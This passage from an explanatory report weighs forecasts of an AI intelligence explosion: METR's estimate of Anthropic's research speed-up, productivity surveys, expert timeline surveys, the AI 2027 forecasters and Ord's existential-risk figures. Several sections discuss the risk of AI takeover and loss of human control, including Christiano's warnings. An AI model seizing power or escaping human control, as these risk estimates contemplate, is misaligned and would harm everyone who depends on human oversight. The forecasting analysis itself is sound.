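The figure of 1.9 depends on how one analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

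If the earlier scores were too low, the real acceleration is smaller than it looks. Naam thinks much of the acceleration is Anthropic catching up with the leaders. The best score by a public model on Epoch's index partly supports him, since it rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, close to the trend since 2024. But public models lag behind unreleased ones, so an acceleration that began inside the companies in mid-2026 might not show up in public scores yet.

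A single large model could also produce what looks like a steeper trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Benjamin Todd pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessors, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can bring future gains forward this way, but it can't make its models five times larger every few months. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the trend afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before, so the jump explains only part of the acceleration.

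According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR's claim about compute is only a partial rebuttal, because it concerns only training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Outsiders can't settle the matter because of the redactions. Some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, but the share that AI caused is much less certain.

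Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that it had not reached this threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models may plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

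On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The declaration is evidence of what Anthropic believes about its next models, and adds little to METR's measurements.

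### What researchers get from AI

Ideally, one would measure AI's contribution with an experiment that randomly allows AI on some tasks and forbids it on others. METR ran such a trial in early 2025, and experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. Later models seem to speed developers up, but METR (2026) no longer considers the method reliable. Some developers refused to take part, and others withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most because they did not want to do them without AI.

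Researchers now rely mainly on self-reports. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates. Anthropic's employees reported a gain of about 12 times in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if these reports were accurate, a company whose engineers work 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

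Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

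The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a less direct measure. When researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, their median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below 12, though the question was hypothetical.

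### Real research tasks

OpenAI also estimated how often agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

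From data of this kind, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the Epoch index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he interpreted OpenAI's earlier figures as showing no growth. The newer figures do show growth, but he finds it far slower than predicted by forecasts that extrapolate METR's chart.

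His conclusion depends heavily on the success rate he chose. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four percentages, and treating the two groups of tasks as three and six hours long, gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 17 minutes. The calculation is rough, and the 80% values lie outside the range of the data, but the 17-minute figure is close to Naam's. Agents seem to be succeeding at longer tasks without becoming much more reliable. This is a weakness for automated research, because a project of ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 11% of the time unless somebody catches the errors.

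Part of the gap between agents' benchmark results and their performance at real work comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who don't know the code, and Naam grants that someone who knows it well might be up to ten times as fast. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. And in METR's original data, systems did worse on messy tasks than on neat ones but improved about as fast on both, as a review on emptysqua.re points out. So Naam has good evidence that benchmarks overstate what agents can do now, but weaker evidence that agents will remain unable to do real work.

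In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to carry out complete research projects on the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they fit the pattern in METR's November update, where models did well on work a computer can check and badly on work that takes judgement.

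Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings and people supervised the work. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to soon, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the world, even if its capabilities improve rapidly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and the spread of those products through society. The later stages are slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because hospitals, courts and other places where errors can do serious harm adopt new tools cautiously. Factories took about forty years to benefit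 fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

A delay of that length, like a long halt to research, matters much less over two centuries than over the next few decades. If the capability for a singularity has a 1% chance of arriving each year and its effects follow forty years later, the delay lowers the chance of those effects appearing within 50 years from 39% to 10%, but lowers the chance within 200 years only from 87% to 80%.

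The delay may also be shortest in AI research. AI companies build the tools, employ people who know how to use them and don't need a regulator's approval to let an agent write code. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. So a feedback loop could gain strength inside a few AI companies while slower adopters, such as hospitals, are still testing the previous year's systems.

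Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of intelligence as a ladder on which machines will climb far above people, and this claim matters more to *p*. They argue that people already extend their abilities with tools, including AI, and that many tasks have limits that extra intelligence cannot remove. For example, they expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting political events. If the work that matters most has such limits, superintelligence may never arrive, rather than just arrive late. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks. But that weakness only shows that models have not yet reached the human level in such work, not whether they could go far beyond it.

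### From a few years to two centuries

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from a forty-hour work week, they will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, this would take a little over three years. Even if doublings started at 3.6 months and each took 20% longer than the one before, horizons would reach a working year in less than three years and a hundred working years in less than thirteen. A moderate slowdown therefore hardly affects a forecast for 2226, but a limit on how long horizons can get could change it completely.

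The data so far cannot show a ceiling unless it is very near. On an S-shaped curve, growth slows in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached. If horizons could never exceed ten work weeks, they would now be growing 10% more slowly than on an exponential curve, doubling every 4 months instead of every 3.6. Published estimates of the doubling time differ by more than this 0.4-month gap.

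METR's factor of two leaves a similar uncertainty, because a single increase over one year fits two explanations. If AI gave Anthropic's researchers a one-time gain by taking over their coding, the pace should stay at about twice the old one. If each improvement speeds up the next, the pace should keep rising, to three and then four times the old one.

Suppose the person in the earlier example, who gives 50% to the view that an explosion is impossible in principle and otherwise gives it a 5% chance each year, raises the 5% to 15% because of the 2026 measurements but keeps the 50% unchanged. The chance of an explosion within ten years doubles from 20% to 40%, while the chance within 200 years stays at 50%. To change the two-century figure, the person would need evidence about whether an explosion is possible at all, such as research that keeps accelerating after AI has taken over the coding,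 or agents that choose research questions better than the people they work for.

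## Expert surveys and forecasts of arrival dates

The usual way to learn how informed people weigh the arguments, models and measurements is to ask them when they expect human-level AI. Published dates now run from 2027 to the end of the century, and nearly all of them fall well within two centuries. The exact date therefore matters less for *p* than how much probability forecasters assign to "never" and what they expect to happen after human-level AI arrives.

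### The survey of 2012 and 2013

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts, including people at two conferences and the hundred most-cited AI researchers (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). About 170 of 549 people replied. They were asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group, and a 90% chance by 2075. About one in six answered that the chance would never reach 90%.

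The respondents' median estimate was a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of such a machine. They put the chance that the whole development would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three.

Multiplying 90% by 75% gives a 68% chance of superintelligence by 2105, which comes close to an estimate of *p*. But multiplying medians can be misleading. Suppose three people give the two steps 90% and 10%, 50% and 50%, and 10% and 90%. The median for each step is 50%, which gives a product of 25%, but the three people's own products are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Superintelligence could also arrive within thirty years through steady human work, without an intelligence explosion.

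### The AI Impacts surveys

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth round of a survey that AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. It came out in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, when the best systems could do far less. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

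The survey has two questions about human-level AI. One is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is when machines will be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. Both are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The table shows the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

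| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two columns contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In the latest round it is 56 years later. AI Impacts assigns respondents to one question or the other at random, so the gap can't be explained by optimists answering one question and pessimists the other.

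AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the framing of the questions probably contribute. People who get the occupation question first estimate dates for several particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. They therefore have a hard case in mind when they are asked about "every occupation". People who get the task question aren't given this reminder. Smaller changes in wording also move the dates. Respondents who estimate the probability for a given year tend to imply later dates than those who estimate the year for a given probability. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi called the 2023 round "a very large survey full of contradictions".

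AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data by Tom Adamczewski, pools the answers to both questions and recommends reporting a range instead of a median. In the pooled results, the surveyed researchers gave full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is a fairer summary than either 2047 or 2116. It cannot simply be extended to 2226, because AI Impacts fits each respondent's few answers with a curve that always climbs to 100%, which excludes the view that full automation may never be possible.

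### What the same researchers expect afterwards

The surveys also asked about Good's feedback loop. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents judged the argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. A majority gave it at least an "about even" chance (defined as 41% to 60%) of being broadly correct. In the 2022 round, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of human-level AI.

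Combining that 60% with the pooled 80% by 2103 gives a 48% chance of superintelligence by 2133. This figure has the same weaknesses as the 68% from Müller and Bostrom's survey. Still, both calculations suggest that AI researchers as a group would put *p* around one half or a little higher, and are much less sure of the second step than of the first.

Survey averages may hide a difference of opinion between company and university researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies in August and September 2025. All accepted that recursive improvement was possible, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased systems,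 which gives them better evidence about the next few years, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. Twenty-five interviews can't show which influence is stronger, but they suggest that a survey's result on the likelihood of an explosion depends on how many company researchers are in the sample. AI Impacts thinks company researchers are probably underrepresented in its own survey, because the leading companies publish less than they used to.

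### Answers about extremely bad outcomes

In the latest round, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very large probabilities. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

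People often quote these figures carelessly. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarised the median view as about a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all", although the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The 10% is also not an estimate of the conditional risk *c*, because respondents were not asked to assume that a singularity happens. Someone who gives a singularity a 50% chance and thinks that all the danger comes from it would need a *c* of 20% to arrive at 10%.

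Estimates also depend on how the question is worded, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods covers four versions. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for catastrophe from future AI advances in general but 10% for catastrophe from people's inability to control advanced AI. The second figure should not be higher, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to catastrophe. Naming a specific cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine.

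By contrast, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers surveyed named a threat to human existence as their greatest worry. Malicious use and misinformation were more common answers. The two surveys are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. But the 10% figure should not be taken as a sign that most researchers live in fear of extinction.

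### A slower forecast from the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) because surveys that run once every year or two can't show who forecasts well. The institute asks the same people for new forecasts every month and can later check them. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

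*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers about AGI that the institute collected in April and May. Its definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

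The experts' unconditional forecast puts the chance of AGI at about 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, so even this slow forecast passes 50% well before the end of the century. But it doesn't cover the chance that AGI leads to an explosion. If the chance of AGI by 2226 is 80%, *p* exceeds 50% only if the chance of an explosion, given AGI, is above 62.5%. If the chance of AGI is 95%, that threshold falls to 53%. Someone who accepts the panel's figures can therefore give *p* almost any value up to 80%, depending on the returns to research and the bottlenecks.

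The question about AGI asks for the probability that "most panellists would agree", and the panel might go on arguing for years after AGI exists. An earlier question about panellists' views led to a different problem. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress in 2030, and had presented the predicted shares as probabilities, an error it corrected in 2025. A forecaster who expects 23% of panellists to choose the fastest description may consider it almost impossible that a majority will.

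On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the dates are earlier. In late July 2026, its median for a "weakly general" AI was August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters, and its median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, from about 1,900. The four-year gap comes largely from the definitions. The second question is harder and requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions. LEAP's definition has no such requirement because it excludes mainly physical work, but the Metaculus date is still almost eighteen years earlier. The Metaculus definition is easier in another respect, since passing a fixed list of tests demands much less than outperforming excellent professionals in every office job, as LEAP's definition requires.

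### The forecast of an explosion in 2027

The earliest arrival dates in prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. On 10 November 2026, a few days after METR's study of Anthropic appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than keep a team of the best human researchers with no AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

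Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend until it reaches the definition.

| What the method uses | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
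| Self-reported gain in productivity, growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research taste is the skill of choosing experiments that turn out to be worthwhile. In the full model's median run, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. A simple model by Tom Davidson puts superintelligence about a year away if better software alone can sustain an explosion. The straight line and the extrapolations of productivity and task shares leave out the speedup from further automation, so their dates may be too late. But employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the dates too early.

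The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from a single company, and METR's study is the main reason for the change. If Anthropic's recent scores partly reflect catching up with its rivals, several of these dates move later together. The forecasters also concede that the study surprised them. By their estimate, it implied that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their fastest forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They list possible faults in the old model but have not firmly established which one caused the error. Because the fault is still unknown, the repaired model deserves less confidence than its narrow range of dates suggests.

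All of these forecasts assume that nobody will deliberately slow development by much. That assumption may be wrong, since OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in September. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of AI researchers preferred a slower pace for the next five years, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one.

A superhuman AI researcher is also only the starting point of the growth models, and its arrival would not settle whether an explosion follows. The update's title dates an "intelligence explosion" to 2027, but most of the extrapolations date its precondition, the arrival of such a researcher.

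In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. If nothing slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Before the November evidence came out, Scott Alexander gave later dates in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He put the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

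### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave his personal view in a November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He saw "a reasonable chance that in a year" companies will produce AI systems much better than humans at almost everything (quoted in Zvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Patel paraphrased his view as a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows development.

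According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a "material risk" within six to eighteen months. His main reason is mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more advances in October than people had in the previous decade. He thinks machine learning could go the same way because it resembles mathematics, although it is messier and depends more on computing power. He said progress can't continue at the current pace indefinitely, but he sees no evidence of a slowdown in the next four years.

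The introduction to Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, reports that he considers the odds of a takeover roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This conditional risk is close in meaning to *c* but adds an assumption about human behaviour. He expects the danger to be lower under realistic policies, though still exceptionally high.

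The comparison with mathematics is informative but limited. A computer can often check a proof, but only some AI research can be checked so easily, and a new training method may need weeks of experiments before anyone knows whether it works. His warning is good evidence that a careful researcher considers a singularity possible very soon, but it adds little to an estimate for 2226 because he gave no numerical probability for later decades.

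### What the doubters doubt

Most well-known sceptics reject these dates but don't deny that machines will eventually match people. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away in an interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. That is later than the AI Futures Project expects, but still early in a two-century window.

Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level AI in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). If he is right, human-level AI will have to wait for a different design, and he is working on one. TVW also reports his view that the risks of an unstoppable takeover are overblown. That view concerns *c*, and someone who agrees with it can still expect a singularity.

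The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that today's systems are AGI, and *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026) reports that he rejected the label for GPT-6 Astra. He may well be right about Astra, since the definitions used by LEAP and AI Impacts require much more than it can do. But even if he is, AGI could still arrive at any later date.

To assign a low *p*, a person must have doubts like those of Thorstad, or of Narayanan and Kapoor, about what happens after machines reach the human level. A survey that asks when human-level AI will arrive doesn't measure these doubts, because people who have them can still give an early date.

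### The record of past forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions of AI's arrival made since 1950. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when the forecaster was writing. Experts' predictions also contradicted one another and looked much like those of non-experts. The latest AI Impacts date for "every task", 18 years after the survey, is within the same 15-to-25-year range.

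However, the AI Impacts date has moved earlier, whereas a date that is always twenty years away would move later as time passes. In the eight years between the first round and the latest, the predicted wait fell from 45 years to 18. Respondents seem to be reacting to evidence, perhaps too slowly. The fall also shows how unstable their answers are. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for "every task" moved 12 years earlier and the date for "every occupation" moved 48 years earlier. Nobody learned enough in one year to justify a 48-year change if the 2022 forecast had been sound.

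Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with about eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. According to Todd, someone who had read a leader's "six months" as "six to eighteen months" would have forecast well.

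He included his own mistakes, such as his prediction as a LEAP panellist in 2025 that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annual revenue of $90 billion at the end of the year, but it was $100 billion by July.

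The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, twelve years later than the median for AI doing every task, which is another contradiction. AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof. When former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress of this kind in 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

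These results are evidence that the experts' dates are too late. But most of the forecasts Todd scored concern benchmarks and revenue over a short period of unusually fast progress. Forecasters who expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now were right. Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, let alone of an explosion, and someone who underestimated AI's score on a mathematics benchmark may still be right that research will hit a bottleneck.

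### Who gives the answers

Low response rates leave room for bias. The 51% of AI Impacts respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome are about 760 people, or 4% of those invited. If everyone who didn't respond would have given a lower chance, the true share among researchers would be close to 4%. That is an extreme assumption, and in 2023 AI Impacts found that most of the groups it compared responded at similar rates. But it couldn't check whether people's existing opinions about AI risk affected whether they responded.

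Other estimates come from samples that aren't presented as representative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that Palisade Research held with current and former staff of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at no less than 10%. Palisade found the participants through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

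The forecasters who expect an explosion soon also know and read one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls them a "small world" and notes that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. In November, the AI Futures Project, Christiano and several bloggers all moved to earlier dates or issued more urgent warnings within weeks of the same METR study, whose most important data Anthropic had redacted. Agreement among people who update on the same report is much weaker evidence than agreement reached for separate reasons.

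After publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project also moved its dates later at the end of 2025, then earlier during 2026, and in November returned to 2027. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but if a year's news can move a median by several years and then back, the next year's news probably can too. Todd cites the group's own estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, so the scenario was too fast but still one of the more accurate forecasts of its time.

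### From dates to two centuries

The late part of a forecaster's probability curve matters most for 2226, but forecasters say the least about it. Alexander, for example, puts the chance of still having no such AI at 50% in 2034 and 25% in 2045. If that chance kept halving every eleven years, it would be about one in 360,000 by 2226. He can't plausibly mean this, since he attributes much of the probability after 2045 to the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", and that doubt would not shrink steadily with time.

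The safest use of a forecast is therefore as a minimum, since an 80% chance by 2100 implies at least an 80% chance by 2226. The last column of the table gives these minimums, multiplied by the chance of superintelligence where a survey included that question.

| Source | Event | Date or probability | Implication for 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machine does most professions as well as a typical person | 50% by 2040–2050, 90% by 2075 | Arrival at least 90%; superintelligence roughly 68% or more |
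| AI Impacts, 2024 round | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 | Arrival at least 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 | Arrival at least 50% |
| AI Impacts, pooled 2023 answers | Either of the two events above | 20% by 2048, 80% by 2103 | Arrival at least 80%; superintelligence roughly 48% or more |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens | Arrival at least 80%; no figure for an explosion |
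| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | Arrival at least 50% |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Arrival at least 75% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | AI takes over AI research; *p* still depends on returns to research |
| Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything | "Reasonable chance" within a year | Possible very soon; no long-run figure |
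| Karpathy | AGI | About a decade away | Arrival likely; no figure for an explosion |

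## Published estimates and rankings of existential risks

To compare AI with hazards such as nuclear weapons or a new virus, researchers have estimated the probability that each will cause an existential catastrophe. A forecast of when AI will overtake people doesn't show which hazard is more dangerous. The best-known estimates come from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Aird (2020) copied Ord's figures for the next hundred years into a database, next to those of other writers.

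| Hazard | Ord's chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All existential risks together | 1 in 6 |

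AI is "unaligned" if its goals conflict with those of people. Ord's figures make unaligned AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war and 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids, though he asked readers to trust only the order of magnitude. His total assumes that people will take the risks seriously and act. If they carry on as usual, he thinks the total will be about twice as high.

Each row covers only the harm that a hazard does directly. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports that Ord attributes more than one percentage point of existential risk to war between great powers, because such a war makes other disasters more likely. That is over ten times his figure for nuclear war. Reasoning similarly, he guessed that removing climate change from the coming century would lower the total risk by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. Counting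 these indirect effects leaves AI in first place but cuts its lead over war from a hundredfold to less than tenfold.

### The evidence behind Ord's figures

Ord bases his estimate of natural risk on our species' survival for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. At 1 in 1,000 it would have been 14%, and at 1 in 10,000, 82%. The record therefore makes a high natural risk very unlikely, but we can't use it to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million. Ord concludes that all natural risks together can't be much above 1 in 10,000 a century.

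Even these rows contain some guesswork. In his Slate Star Codex review of the book, Scott Alexander reports that large supervolcanoes erupt about once every 80,000 years, or a 1 in 800 chance per century. Ord's 1 in 10,000 then implies that about 8% of such eruptions would permanently end civilisation. Geologists can estimate the eruption rate, but nobody has observed how often an eruption destroys an industrial civilisation.

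Humanity's survival since the Stone Age is no evidence about dangers that people have only recently created. Ord expected the worst effects of a nuclear winter to fall on inland and temperate regions, and thought that enough people in places such as New Zealand would probably survive a nuclear war to repopulate the Earth. He also found it hard to see how even extreme global warming could make every part of the planet uninhabitable.

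Since AI offers no comparable record, Ord divided the question into two steps. He gave a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within the century. If they do, he gave an 80% chance that humanity will stay in charge of its future. The existential risk from AI is then

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The first number reflects what Ord took to be the overall view of AI experts, and the second is his own judgement. In the book he preferred to start with an overall impression and adjust it, and he rejected the sceptical approach of starting with a tiny probability and raising it only in response to hard evidence. Thorstad, by contrast, starts from scepticism, treating a singularity as an extraordinary claim. The two approaches would lead to similar answers if there were plenty of evidence, but when there is little, the starting point largely determines the result.

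Ord's 20% is close in meaning to the conditional risk *c*, but its condition is that AI surpasses people, whether or not an intelligence explosion follows. If he considers an explosion more dangerous than gradual progress, his *c* is above 20%.

Other starting assumptions lead to very different estimates. In *Critical Review of The Precipice* (2020), James Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI over the same hundred years at 0.05%, 1/200 of Ord's figure, although he considered only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. He put the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. Fodor thought nobody had enough information to make sensible estimates, and gave his own mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

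### What Ord has changed since 2020

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord did not change his estimates. He had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. He did say in which direction the risks had changed.

He thought the risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer following the worst path modelled, and the UN's climate panel had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of the existential risk had come from the possibility of warming above that range. Lower emissions reduced the danger itself, while the research on warming showed that the danger had always been smaller than thought. Similarly, new evidence about the returns to AI research can change an estimate of *p* without changing the danger from AI.

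Ord thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and the foundation that supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. His low estimate had depended partly on the size of existing arsenals, which he now expected to grow. He saw no clear trend in pandemic risk. Scientists had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years for any vaccine, but language models might help more people make a biological weapon.

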